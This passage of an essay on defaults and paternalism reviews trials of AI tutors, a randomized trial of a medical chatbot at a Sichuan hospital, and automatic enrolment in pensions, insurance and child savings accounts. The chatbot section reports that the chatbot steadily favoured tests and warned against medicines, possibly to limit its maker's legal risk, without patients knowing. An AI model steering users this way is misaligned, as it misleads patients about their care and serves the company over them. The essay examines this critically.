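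The parents may have made a difference by telling children who already knew about the tutoring to use it. If so, the messages relied on the parents' authority over the student, and a text to an adult about a tax credit can't rely on anything similar. Some parents may also have helped their children log on or set aside a quiet hour for tutoring.

College students, who are adults and have chosen their courses, use an optional AI tutor somewhat more. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a chatbot built into a learning platform at ten institutions, using data on 11,406 class enrolments by 10,629 students. In one semester of 2025, students used the tutor at least once in 60.8% of these enrolments. Among the enrolments with any use, the median was five conversations, and a quarter had only one. Across all enrolments, including those with no use, the median was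 one conversation.

Even this overstates ordinary use, because the researchers chose the institutions and classes where most students had adopted the tutor. The number of users peaked early in the semester and then fell, but the remaining users used it more over time. Students at highly selective universities were no more likely than others to use it, but 19% of their conversations were long ones aimed at understanding, compared with 12% elsewhere.

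Teachers may be able to change this by building AI into the course. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors design their own AI activities, such as role-play with simulated clients and coaching for exams. A lottery decided which classes got them first. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by about 0.3 standard deviations (plausible range 0.06 to 0.59). Many instructors still reported uneven use, and one said that some students used the AI a lot "while the rest used it once". Some of the gain may have come from instructors rethinking their courses, but it was much larger than the gain in Tennessee.

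### A tutor that appears unasked

A second experiment in Hamilton County tested what happens when students can't avoid the tutor so easily. For *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built a practice website, NUMI, which more than 6,000 middle-school students used for one class period in March 2026. The website gave a randomly chosen half of the students an AI tutor. Separately, it randomly chose half to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, while the others could move on when they liked.

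After a student's first mistake, the AI tutor led them through the solution step by step without being asked, and it stepped in again after some later mistakes. Students without AI saw a written solution instead. About a week later, all students took a short test, without AI, on the topic they had practised and on one they had not.

The three-in-a-row rule by itself made students work more. In the first exercise they completed 4.6 more questions and spent nearly seven minutes longer, and the share who reached three correct answers in a row rose by 29 percentage points, but a week later they did no better on the test. Some had probably guessed, or repeated a method just long enough to meet the requirement.

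Adding AI to the rule helped students recover from mistakes but slowed them down. After a mistake, their next answer was 8.5 percentage points more likely to be right, although reaching a correct answer took almost three minutes longer. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the tutor also affected who made mistakes. On the later test, 40.2% of students with both the rule and AI correctly answered the question from the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those with the rule alone. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time, so the result is promising but not conclusive. The two groups did not differ in this way on the topic they had not practised, which makes it more likely that the tutor taught them something. For students who were free to move on, AI made no clear difference to test results.

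Compulsion led to more practice, and perhaps a little more learning when combined with a tutor. One lesson can't show whether the effect would grow over a year or whether students would learn to click through the walkthroughs without reading them. More use also doesn't guarantee more learning. In an experiment cited by Oreopoulos and Low, human tutors got children in American elementary schools to use a reading program more but did not raise their achievement.

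### Why steering children is easier to defend

Making students answer a chatbot's questions after every error in a mathematics lesson hardly seems paternalistic. An employer who did this to an accountant for her own good would be treating her like a child, and there are good reasons for the difference.

Adults can usually claim to know their own purposes better than whoever is steering them, but a 12-year-old who clicks past a mistake is not expressing a settled view about how much algebra they will need. They have little experience of what follows from falling behind, and the person harmed will be the adult they become, who can't object now. Learning mathematics also gives that adult more choices, so a small restriction now can serve their freedom later. The restriction is small because the law already requires the child to be educated and the school has already put them in the session,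 so the tutor limits only how they spend the half-hour.

This defence justifies steering only when it helps the child, and a school that overrides a child's choice must show that it does. NUMI's rule without AI fails that test on the present evidence, since it took nearly seven more minutes of a lesson and produced no lasting gain. The rule with AI has a better case, strong enough to justify a trial but not use in every lesson in the district. Schools should judge such a tutor by what students can later do without it, not by the number of conversations, which will rise whenever the software becomes harder to avoid.

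The defence is also weaker for older students. A 17-year-old who has used an AI tutor for a month and prefers a textbook may well know how they learn best. University students are adults, but by enrolling in a course they broadly agreed to do the coursework their lecturer sets, which can include AI exercises.

Children should still get some say. A school can tell them why the tutor interrupts, let them ask a human instead, and let those who already understand the topic prove it and move on. A student who keeps dismissing the tutor may be avoiding work or may find its explanations poor, and a teacher can find out which by asking. Schools should be much more wary of drawing children in by making the software seem like a friend than of using a rule about three correct answers, whose purpose children can see. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, that AI tutors might improve as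 they become more like human ones, but its reporter doubted that we would want chatbots to seem too human to children.

Parents need to know that the school uses an AI tutor, what it stores, who can read their child's messages and how good the evidence is. They should also be able to refuse the chatbot without taking their child out of the lesson. A version without AI is practical, since half the students in the NUMI experiment practised the same exercises on the same website with written solutions. On the best estimate, using that version would have lowered the result of a child under the three-in-a-row rule by about three percentage points on one test question. That difference is too small and uncertain to justify overruling a parent who does not want a company to hold a record of their child's mistakes. The school could still rightly refuse a parent who wanted the child to skip mathematics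 altogether.

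## A free chatbot for hospital patients in China

In June 2025 a large public hospital in China's Sichuan province began sending some patients a link to a free medical chatbot before they saw a doctor. Unlike the Tennessee schools, which set aside time for their students, the hospital didn't set aside time for patients to use it. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026) matched the chatbot's logs with the hospital's records to follow patients from the offer, through the conversation, to what the doctor prescribed.

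### Two lotteries

The hospital's doctors handle about 900 outpatient visits a day, at roughly nine minutes each. Patients book specialists directly and have no family doctor to explain what their symptoms might mean, so they have few other places to get advice.

The experiment ran for a month. A lottery first picked 117 of the 179 doctors on duty. For each online booking with one of these doctors, a second lottery decided whether the patient got the chatbot. Patients of the other 62 doctors never got it.

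| Group | Completed visits |
|---|---|
| Offered the chatbot | 5,828 |
| Not offered it, same doctors | 5,838 |
| Not offered it, other doctors | 6,010 |

The same doctors treated the top two groups, so the difference between those groups is the effect of the offer. The difference between the bottom two shows whether meeting chatbot users changed how doctors treated their other patients.

Patients in the top group received a personal link as soon as they booked, on average about a day before the appointment. The hospital also sent them a message encouraging them to use it. They did not have to apply or pay.

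Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits, or 17.1%. About four in five conversations consisted of one message and one reply. Two thirds of the messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong.

### Who used it and who is ill

Use of the chatbot fell by about six percentage points for every ten years of age, which implies a rate of roughly 26% for a 30-year-old and 5% for a 65-year-old. Men were 5.5 points more likely to use it than women of the same age and occupation, although women made 64% of the visits. The gender gap ran in the same direction in Denmark and Kenya. People with formal jobs were about seven points more likely to use the chatbot than farmers, who made 44% of the visits. First-time visitors used it slightly more than returning patients.

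Illness in the general population follows nearly the opposite pattern. *Trends in health service needs, utilization, and non-communicable chronic diseases burden* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that 59% of Chinese people aged 60 and over had a chronic disease in 2018. *Changes of Adult Population Health Status in China from 2003 to 2008* reports that 22% of women and 18% of men had been ill in the previous two weeks. In Tibet, which borders Sichuan, 18% of employed people, 29% of the unemployed and 37% of the retired had recently been ill, according to *Illness prevalence rate in Tibet, China* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2020).

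Older people may also find medical information harder to use. *The impact of demographic characteristics on health literacy* reports that in Shandong province, 17.6% of people aged 25 to 34 could find, understand and apply health information well enough to count as health-literate, compared with 9.2% of those aged 55 to 64.

These figures don't prove that the chatbot missed the patients who needed it most. Everyone in the experiment was about to see a doctor, and a 70-year-old collecting her usual blood-pressure tablets may need less advice than a 30-year-old with an unexplained pain. The higher use among first-time visitors fits this explanation, but differences in need are unlikely to account for the whole age gap. Wu and colleagues found that 31% of people aged 60 and over had impaired vision, which makes it hard to read a long reply on a phone. The experiment also left out the third of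 patients who came without an online booking, who are probably less comfortable with a chatbot.

### From the offer to its users

Patients who were offered the chatbot left with fewer prescriptions and had more tests. The effects are in percentage points.

| Outcome of the visit | Share of all visits | Effect of the offer | Estimated effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 | −27 |
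| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16 |
| Return visit within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 | −7 |

The evidence is strong for prescriptions and tests but weak for return visits.

The effect of the offer averages over users and non-users:

effect of the offer = (share who use it × effect on users) + (share who don't × effect on non-users)

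If the offer has no effect on people who ignore it, the second part is zero. Dividing the effect of the offer by the take-up rate then gives the effect on users, as it did for the Pennsylvania callers:

−4.6 ÷ 0.171 ≈ −27

EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide for researchers who run experiments, calls this assumption the exclusion restriction. It is doubtful here because patients got more than a link. Under the plan registered before the trial began (Chen 2025, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare*), the hospital would also prompt the patients sent the link to learn about their condition and prepare for the visit, while the others would get only the usual confirmation. Someone who ignored the chatbot could still have followed the prompt and looked up their symptoms elsewhere.

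A fall of 27 points is very large for a conversation that usually lasted one message, so the prompt alone may well have contributed to it. If the prompt made the 83% who did not use the chatbot one percentage point less likely to get a prescription, that would account for 0.8 points of the 4.6-point fall, and the effect on users would be 3.8 ÷ 0.171, or about 22 points.

### Why low take-up hides an effect

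With the same effect on each user, offering the chatbot would have reduced prescriptions by just over one percentage point if only 5% of patients had used it, and by 16 points if 60% had.

Low take-up also makes an effect harder to detect. In the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, the economist David McKenzie explains that the number of people an experiment needs usually rises with the inverse square of take-up. At 17.1% take-up, an experiment would need about 34 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.171²) as one in which everybody uses the service. A small trial of this chatbot could easily have found no effect, and its sponsors might have abandoned a service that made a large difference to a few people. The AI tutor in Tennessee may have had the same problem.

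A hospital deciding whether to send out links needs to know the effect of the offer, but a patient deciding whether to open one would want to know the effect on users. Neither figure predicts what would happen if everyone used the chatbot, since the 27 points apply to people who chose to use it and others might respond differently. McKenzie notes that the people a programme could help most are sometimes the least likely to take it up, as when badly managed firms don't know that they are badly managed. The same could be true of patients who don't realise how little they understand about their illness. But patients who ignored the chatbot may also be more inclined to do whatever the doctor says, and if so, using it would change less for them.

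### What the chatbot advised

Chen and colleagues used another AI model, GPT-4o, to classify 1,192 of the chatbot's replies by whether they recommended a treatment or test and whether they cautioned against it.

| Topic | Share of replies that mentioned it | Recommended without caution | Included a caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 58% | 94.5% | 3.3% |
| Medicines in general | 59% | 19.1% | 69.7% |
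| Antibiotics | 18% | 7.8% | 87.6% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 11% | 3.8% | 90.8% |

The shares in the last two columns are calculated only from replies that mentioned the topic. Patients asked about medicines or tests in only about one message in ten, so the chatbot usually raised these topics itself.

The chatbot's advice tended to favor the changes later seen in treatment, but direct warnings can't explain all of those changes. About 131 replies mentioned traditional medicine, so at most 14% of the 956 conversations did, yet prescriptions for it fell by an estimated 13 percentage points among users. Warnings alone could cause that fall only if nearly every patient who was told about traditional medicine would otherwise have been prescribed it, but only 18% of visits end with such a prescription. The estimate is imprecise, and the true fall could be as small as five points. If the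 fall was close to 13 points, the chatbot must also have made patients warier of medicines in general, or the hospital's prompt must have had an effect of its own.

Chen and colleagues attribute the leaning to legal risk. A company may be sued if its chatbot recommends a medicine that harms someone, whereas the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary scan. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models list protecting the company from legal harm as one of their aims.

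The researchers gave the patients' opening messages to six widely used models to see whether other chatbots make similar recommendations. Each model recommended tests without caution at least 92% of the time. For medicines, the rate ranged from 10% to 56%, depending on the model and its instructions. The medical evidence is the same for every model, so this wide range suggests that the makers' choices matter, though some of it comes from how the researchers classified phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe".

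It does not show that fear of lawsuits drove those choices. A careful doctor who knew a stranger only from a text message would also suggest a test before a drug. Chen did not predict in the registered plan which way the advice would lean, so the legal explanation deserves less confidence than the measured effects on treatment.

Not every chatbot discourages medicines. For *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases*, Si, Meng and colleagues posed as patients in 384 conversations with ERNIE Bot, made by the Chinese company Baidu. ERNIE Bot recommended unnecessary tests in 91.9% of the conversations and unnecessary medicines in 57.8%. Prescriptions might therefore have risen at a hospital that chose it.

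A chatbot's instructions matter as well as its model. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared two chatbots that Google had built on the same model. American adults were more satisfied with the one that led them through a structured preparation for their appointment than with the one that had minimal instructions.

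### Was the chatbot a benefit?

Chinese doctors are known to overprescribe, particularly antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary. The reductions were also largest where overuse was most likely. Among doctors who had prescribed more antibiotics than most of their department before the experiment, the offer reduced antibiotic prescriptions by about 2.2 points, compared with 0.3 among the rest. The pattern for traditional medicine was similar. But a doctor who prescribes often has more prescriptions that could be cut, including necessary ones.

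The other records are inconclusive. Total spending hardly changed, because patients spent less on medicines and apparently more on tests. A patient who doesn't come back within two weeks may have recovered, given up or gone to another hospital.

Suppose that avoiding an unnecessary prescription is worth ¥100 to a patient, and missing a necessary one is as bad as losing ¥1,000. Then, leaving tests aside, the chatbot does more harm than good if more than one in eleven of the missing prescriptions were necessary. Nobody knows the proportion, but independent doctors could estimate it by reviewing a sample of the records without knowing who had been offered the chatbot. They could judge the extra tests in the same way.

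Patients' opinions were mixed. In a survey after the visit, 83% of those offered the chatbot were very satisfied with the consultation, compared with about 86% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that fewer of them intended to follow the doctor's advice fully (84.5%, compared with 90%). Among chatbot users who answered the survey, 84% rated it very helpful. However, only 13% of patients responded, and fewer did so in the group offered the chatbot. Hospital records show no clear change in whether patients bought the medicines or completed the tests their doctors ordered.

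Lower satisfaction is poor evidence of harm. A patient who wanted antibiotics for a cold may be annoyed to leave without them but is no worse off. A weaker intention to follow the doctor's advice could be good or bad, depending on whether the advice was right. Chen and colleagues therefore do not say whether patients were better or worse off overall.

### Giving everyone the same adviser

Take-up was 17%, and the hospital could try to raise it by making the chatbot part of booking an appointment. About 600 patients a day book online. If 80% of them used the chatbot and responded as the first users did, about 130 fewer patients a day would leave with a prescription and about 77 more would have a test. This would change the hospital's treatment policy without any doctor having decided to change it.

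Giving everyone the same adviser by default therefore gives everyone its leanings. Human doctors have leanings too, but they differ, so a patient can seek a second opinion and one doctor's errors partly offset another's. A single chatbot pushes all its users the same way. China Daily reports that AQ, a health service launched in 2025 by the Chinese company Ant, handles more than ten million consultations a day by the company's count. If it wrongly discouraged users from taking a medicine in one consultation out of a hundred, that would happen more than 100,000 times a day.

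In the Sichuan hospital, doctors still decided on the treatment after patients had used the chatbot. Among doctors who said that patients' outside knowledge was very helpful, prescriptions fell by about ten points and testing rose by about nine. Among the others, prescriptions fell by 3.5 points and testing hardly changed. So doctors can limit a chatbot's influence, whether that influence is good or bad. People who ask a chatbot at home and never see a doctor don't have this check.

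A right to switch the adviser off protects users only to a limited extent, because users who see only their own conversations can't tell that it recommends nearly every test it mentions. Its influence may also last after they stop using it. Three to six months later, long after the links had expired, visits by patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, though the evidence for this is weak.

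Steering patients away from medicines for their own good, without telling them, would be paternalistic. Doing it to protect a company from lawsuits is even harder to justify. A hospital that provides a chatbot to every patient should therefore first test what it tends to recommend, publish the results and have its own doctors set the instructions. It should also tell patients that the chatbot tends to suggest tests and warn against medicines, so that they can allow for this when they talk to the doctor.

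### Patients without the chatbot

Leaving the chatbot optional also has a drawback, because its effects did not spread to patients who were not offered it. Those patients got much the same treatment whether or not their doctor saw other patients who had been offered it, and doctors did not keep prescribing less after the experiment ended. Chen and colleagues conclude that unequal use of AI may lead directly to unequal benefit, with younger, employed men gaining most.

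That conclusion assumes the chatbot was beneficial, but the experiment did not establish this. If its warnings kept people from medicines they needed, the older patients who ignored it were better off. Doctors also had little chance to learn from the chatbot, because the experiment lasted only a month and patients used the chatbot before only about one in twelve of their online bookings. If most patients arrived with the same advice for years, doctors might change how they treat everyone.

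The hospital should therefore find out whether the missing prescriptions were necessary before it tries to close the gap in chatbot use. If the advice proves sound, a volunteer in the waiting room could ask the chatbot older patients' questions and read them the replies. That would reach people who can't manage a long text on a phone, including some who came without booking online. Patients who prefer to hear only from the doctor could still decline.

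## Automatic enrolment in pensions, health insurance and child savings

A hospital that included a chatbot with every booking would be deciding what happens to patients who do nothing. Employers and governments have made such decisions about people's money and insurance for decades, and researchers have followed some of the results for years. Under automatic enrolment, an organisation signs people up without an application, and they can usually opt out.

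### Retirement saving at one American company

Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account into which staff pay part of their wages. The employer often adds money of its own, called a match. Staff traditionally had to sign up. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large company that in 1998 began enrolling new staff unless they refused. The company put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund, and they could change the rate or the fund whenever they liked.

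By mid-1999, 86% of the people hired under the new rule were saving, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it, although the earlier group had had longer to join. Participation rose most among the lowest paid, from 13% to 80% for staff earning less than $20,000 with a similar length of service.

However, 61% of the savers hired under the new rule kept both the 3% rate and the default fund, a combination that only about 1% of earlier savers had picked. The company added 50 cents for every dollar an employee saved, up to 6% of pay, so someone earning $40,000 who stayed at 3% missed $600 a year in company contributions. The default raised saving among people who would otherwise have saved nothing, but some employees probably saved less than they would have if they had signed up themselves.

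### Why the long-run gain is smaller

Results like these helped make automatic enrolment common. *Nudges and Retirement Saving*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that 40% of American private-sector workers belong to savings plans that use it. A 2022 law requires it in most new 401(k) plans.

The early studies mostly measured participation in the first year or two. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) looked at what happens to the money afterwards. Several of these researchers had written early papers on how strongly defaults affect saving. Workers often change jobs, and those who leave before a set period of service can lose the employer's match. Many also withdraw their savings when they leave. Some plans raise each saver's contribution a little every year by default, but many savers opt out of the increases.

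After allowing for all this, Choi and colleagues estimate that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by 0.6% of income, or $240 a year for someone earning $40,000. Automatic increases also lose much of their effect. The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* summarises results from firms that introduced automatic enrolment and automatic increases together. Given workers' actual behaviour, staff hired after the change saved 0.8% of income more than those hired before it, compared with 3.5% under optimistic assumptions.

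The gain can disappear when a worker changes jobs. A hypothetical worker earns $40,000, contributes the default 3% for 18 months and then leaves. She withdraws the $1,800 she has saved and loses the $900 her employer added, because she left before the three years required to keep it. She starts her next job with no retirement savings. The money may have helped her pay rent between jobs, though she would usually owe an extra 10% US tax for withdrawing it early.

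The gain also shrinks because people who aren't enrolled automatically catch up. A chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that at one employer where staff had to sign up themselves, participation rose from about 25% in the first month to 80% by the twentieth. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) examined more than 100 American plans and a representative group of British workers. Automatic enrolment raised saving substantially after 12 months, but the gain had shrunk by 36 months and the average increase was modest.

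An earlier draft, Choukhmane (2019), found that employees offset the early gain by saving less later. It predicted almost no effect on lifetime wealth except among the lowest lifetime earners. The published version also finds that automatic enrolment makes savings significantly less unequal. So for most workers, the default mainly brings forward saving they would have done anyway. The best justification for it is that it also enrols a smaller group who might never have started saving.

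### Why people stay with a default

Leaving a default takes effort, because an employee has to find the form, compare the funds and settle on a rate. Choukhmane estimates that workers behave as if switching cost them about $250, while previous estimates were in the thousands. According to an earlier summary of Choukhmane's paper, the estimates differ because someone who saves nothing this year can save more next year. Workers therefore lose less by waiting than the previous studies assumed, so a smaller obstacle is enough to explain why they wait.

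Even $250 is a lot for a form that might take an hour. Present bias can explain why the amount is so high. Like the pensioner who kept putting off a claim, an employee can keep putting off the form and stay at 3% for years without deciding that 3% is right.

Some people also take the default as advice. Madrian and Shea think this was one reason staff kept the default fund. A new employee who knows nothing about investing may reasonably assume the company chose the fund carefully, even if it only wanted to avoid complaints.

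An experiment in Afghanistan helps distinguish between these explanations. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani randomly assigned employees to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Enrolling them by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as adding 50 cents to every dollar they saved. Further tests suggested that the default worked mainly because of present bias and the mental effort of working out how much to save. Advice may matter more for an American choosing among investment funds.

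The employees enrolled by default also became more likely to choose to save on their own after the study ended. So a default can lead people to want something by giving them experience of it, much as the Maltese carpenter might come to value a chatbot after using one for a month.

An organisation that wants people to reconsider a default needs to know why they keep it. A shorter form helps people who are put off by the effort, and a deadline helps those who procrastinate. Neither helps much when employees trust a poor default because they think the company recommends it. The company needs to tell those employees that the default is not a recommendation.

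### Health insurance in Massachusetts

Massachusetts offered subsidised health insurance to people on low incomes several years before the rest of the United States did. Once the state had found an applicant eligible, it asked them to choose a private plan. When some of the poorest applicants, who could get a plan free, did not choose one, the state chose for them. After the state suspended this policy, people who did not choose a plan stayed uninsured.

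*Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* (Shepard and Wagner, 2025) reports that the extra step reduced enrolment by 33%. An earlier version, *Reducing Ordeals through Automatic Enrollment* (Shepard and Wagner, 2023), calculates that premiums would have had to rise by 57%, or $470, to have the same effect.

These people had already applied, so they knew about the programme, and any shame about asking for help had not stopped them. A few may have found other insurance while they waited, but the size of the fall is strong evidence that a small hassle can stop people from getting something they have asked for.

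The people who lost coverage were disproportionately young, healthy and poor. Sick people tended to stay covered despite the extra step, as a defender of ordeals would hope, but the step also shut out the most disadvantaged applicants.

Shepard and Wagner's deeper objection is that, in insurance, the people who value coverage least also tend to be the cheapest to cover, because both depend on how ill they expect to be. The council's form in the earlier example could be worthwhile because everyone cost the same to serve, however little they valued the service. The figures below are invented.

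| Applicant | Value of a year's coverage | Cost of their care | Net gain from covering them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 25-year-old | $400 | $250 | $150 |
| 55-year-old with diabetes | $8,000 | $7,900 | $100 |

A step that deters people as much as a $470 charge keeps out the 25-year-old but not the 55-year-old. Excluding the 25-year-old saves $250 but gives up coverage worth $400, a larger net gain than covering the 55-year-old produces. This happens because the step selects people by how much they value insurance, while the state needs to compare that value with the cost of covering them.

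The step also cuts spending by less than it cuts enrolment. If 33 of 99 members leave and each costs $2,000 a year, while the other 66 cost $4,000 each, enrolment falls by a third but spending falls by only a fifth. The average cost per member rises from about $3,330 to $4,000, which could push up premiums in a market where they have to cover the full cost.

Some ordeals may still be justified, but an agency can't defend one merely by showing that the people it deters have little use for the benefit. The agency also has to show that serving them would cost more than the benefit is worth to them.

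### Savings accounts for every British child

The British government created Child Trust Funds so that every child would reach adulthood with some savings. Children born between 1 September 2002 and 2 January 2011 qualified. The government usually paid in £250 at the start, with more for children in poorer families. It cut the payments in 2010 and ended them in 2011. Parents received a voucher to open an account. If they did not use it, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, opened one for the child.

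HMRC opened 28% of the accounts in this way, according to *Investigation into Child Trust Funds* (2023), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. These accounts went to about 1.7 million children who would otherwise have had none. As with American pensions, the default helped poorer people most. The report found that children from low-income families held 51% of the accounts HMRC opened, compared with 36% of all accounts.

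The default gave every eligible child an account, but it did not ensure that they would know about it at 18, when they could withdraw the money. The first accounts matured in September 2020.

| Date | Matured accounts | Still unclaimed | Share unclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 320,000 | 145,000 | 45% |
| April 2025 | 3,043,000 | 758,000 | 25% |
| April 2026 | 3,784,000 | 827,000 | 22% |

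The 2025 figures come from HMRC's *Commentary for Annual savings statistics* (2025). *How to find a Child Trust Fund* (Yurday, 2026) reports that unclaimed accounts held an average of £2,310 in April 2026, or about £1.9 billion in total. The number of unclaimed accounts is rising while the share is falling, because new accounts mature every month and many owners take a while to collect.

These figures don't show exactly how many young people are unaware of their money. According to HM Treasury's *Government steps up drive to reconnect young people* (2026), some owners have decided to leave it invested. But HMRC does not count an account as unclaimed if the provider automatically moved it into an ISA, an ordinary tax-free savings account, even though its owner may never have heard of either account.

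Families who paid into an account probably talked about it, while a child whose parents ignored the voucher is less likely to have heard about the account from them. The National Audit Office reports that 37% of accounts received money from relatives or friends between 2005 and 2010. Accounts that owners claimed or providers transferred in 2024–25 averaged £3,203, while those still unclaimed at the end of that year averaged £1,980. The larger sums may have given people more reason to look, but they may also belong to people whose parents had told them about the account.

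Owners can find their account for free by giving HMRC their National Insurance number, the personal number used for tax and benefits. They usually learn the provider's name within three weeks. Yet Yurday reports that some people have paid firms £400, more than a sixth of the average balance, to locate an account. HMRC plans to write to every 21-year-old with an unclaimed account, according to HM Treasury's *Economic Secretary on a drive to help young people*.

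These letters have a better chance of working than the texts about California's tax credit, because HMRC knows that the recipients have an account, and they don't have to file a tax return to get the money. The letters would be better if they named the provider, which would remove the three-week wait, and if they were sent when people turned 18 instead of 21.

Some young adults cannot claim the money in their account even if they know about it. An estimated 63,000 to 126,000 lack the mental capacity to manage their finances, and their families have had to go through a court to reach the money. The scheme's designers had planned for parents who did nothing when the account was set up, but they had not planned for this problem. The Ministry of Justice's *Child Trust Fund injustice to end under Government plans* (2026) announces a law that would let parents and carers apply directly to the provider.

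### American accounts that parents must ask for

The United States has begun a similar scheme without automatic enrolment. Trump accounts are investment accounts for children under 18, and the government pays $1,000 into the account of each eligible child born from 2025 to 2028. Parents must request an account, and the IRS's *4 million children have been signed up for Trump Accounts* (2026) describes a one-page form that they can send with their tax return. They must then follow instructions in an e-mail from the US Treasury to complete the set-up.

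By the end of March 2026, parents had signed up more than 4 million children. On 22 July, less than three weeks after the accounts opened, Fortune (2026) reported 6.5 million, of whom 1.5 million qualified for the $1,000. Five days later, Cornell College's *$1.5 Billion Deposited in Child Retirement Accounts* (2026) put the figures at 7 million and 1.7 million.

There are about 73.1 million children in the United States, according to InvestmentNews' *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups* (2026), so just under 10% had signed up. For most children, an account is only a place to save, and many parents may not want one. The $1,000 payment is a better test of take-up because it is free money. About 3.6 million babies are born in the country each year, or roughly 5.6 million between January 2025 and late July 2026, so take-up of the payment was about 30%. That should rise, since parents of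 the youngest babies had little time to apply.

Some of the children counted had not yet received the money. At $1,000 each, 1.7 million children should have received $1.7 billion, but deposits from all sources came to just over $1.5 billion. This fits Fortune's report of parents whose payments had not arrived.

| | Child Trust Fund | Trump account |
|---|---|---|
| If parents do nothing | HMRC opened an account | No account and no $1,000 |
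| Children with an account or sign-up | All who qualified, about 6.3 million | About 7 million of 73.1 million |
| Who misses out | Adults who don't know they have money | Children whose parents don't apply |

InvestmentNews reports that experts worry poorer families are falling behind. Sending the form with a tax return is convenient for those who file one, but the California trials showed how hard it is to reach families who earn too little to have to file. HMRC's default covered such families even if they did nothing. One advantage of the American scheme is that every child who gets the money has a parent who once knew about it.

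Even though 827,000 accounts in Britain are unclaimed, it would be better to open accounts automatically and keep reminding the owners that they exist than to make parents apply. An adult can still find a forgotten account, but a child whose parents never applied would not have the $1,000.

Automatic enrolment removes the need to claim a benefit, but people may still need to know they have it if using it requires them to act. A pension contribution goes into the fund every payday whether or not the worker thinks about it, and a hospital may discover that an unconscious patient has insurance. But people who don't know they are insured may avoid the doctor for fear of the bill.

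### Freedom to leave and its critics

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known defence of defaults in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003) and later in their book *Nudge* (2008). A company must either enrol employees who return no form or leave them out. Because either choice affects how many save, Thaler and Sunstein argue, the company should pick the one most likely to make employees better off by their own standards. They call this libertarian paternalism, and it depends on people being able to leave with little or no trouble or expense.

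Leaving people out by default is also a choice, so Massachusetts did not become neutral when it stopped picking plans for applicants. But the need for some default does not make any particular default good. Sellers can also argue that some default is necessary when they defend their own, such as renewing free AI subscriptions at full price.

Critics also doubt that being free to opt out protects people as well as it seems to. In *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue that some nudges threaten people's control over their own decisions, even though they remove no options. Automatic enrolment works largely because employees do not weigh the decision, whereas a leaflet on saving gives them reasons they can consider and reject.

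The evidence on why defaults hold partly supports this objection. If leaving were as easy in practice as it is on paper, far fewer people would have kept a contribution rate and a fund that hardly anybody had chosen before. The right to leave is still valuable, especially to someone with a strong reason to use it, but the fact that people stay is only weak evidence that they consent.

The other common objection is that planners make mistakes. The economist Edward Glaeser argued in *Paternalism and Psychology* (2006) that officials err too, and have less reason to correct their errors because the consequences fall on others. The American company's 3% default, which left many staff without the full employer match, is a mild example of a planner's mistake.

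*Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* describes a worse default. The employer matched only contributions above 12%, so 12% was probably the wrong rate for most people. They could have saved more and received a match, or saved less and had more to spend. A year after joining, only about a quarter of employees were still at the default, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. But those who stayed earned about a third less than their contribution rate would normally suggest, so lower-paid employees were the most exposed to the employer's mistake.

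The more harm a bad default can do, the harder it should therefore be for an organisation to impose one. The poorest applicants in Massachusetts had asked for insurance and paid nothing for it, so completing their claim hardly overrode their wishes. A Child Trust Fund took no money from the child, but pension enrolment takes part of a worker's wages. A worker who puts $1,200 into a pension instead of paying off a $1,200 credit-card debt at 25% interest pays about $300 a year in interest. The employer's match may make up for that, but only if the worker stays in the job long enough to keep it.

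### Judging a default when choices depend on it

Thaler and Sunstein want a default that makes people better off by their own standards. Economists usually infer those standards from what people choose, but these choices change with the default. If most staff save when the company enrols them and most don't when they have to sign up themselves, their behaviour seems to support both policies.

Douglas Bernheim, Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov address this problem in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (2015). They treat one outcome as clearly better than another for a worker only if she would choose it under every default relevant to her welfare. Where her choices conflict, they report a range instead of a single answer.

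An employee might prefer whichever savings rate is the default, 3% or 6%. When the default is 6%, she would have to be paid $200 to accept 3%. When it is 3%, she would pay $100 to stay there. Moving her from 3% to 6% therefore leaves her between $100 worse off and $200 better off. If she had misread her employer's match when the default was 3%, that would be a good reason to ignore that choice, and the estimate would be a gain of $200.

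The method gives a range where people's choices can't settle the answer, but that range may be too wide to guide a company. Narrowing it requires judging which choices were mistakes, and that depends on why people stay with the default. Bernheim and colleagues therefore get different results depending on whether people find the form a real burden, procrastinate, aren't paying attention, or use the default as a starting point for their own estimate.

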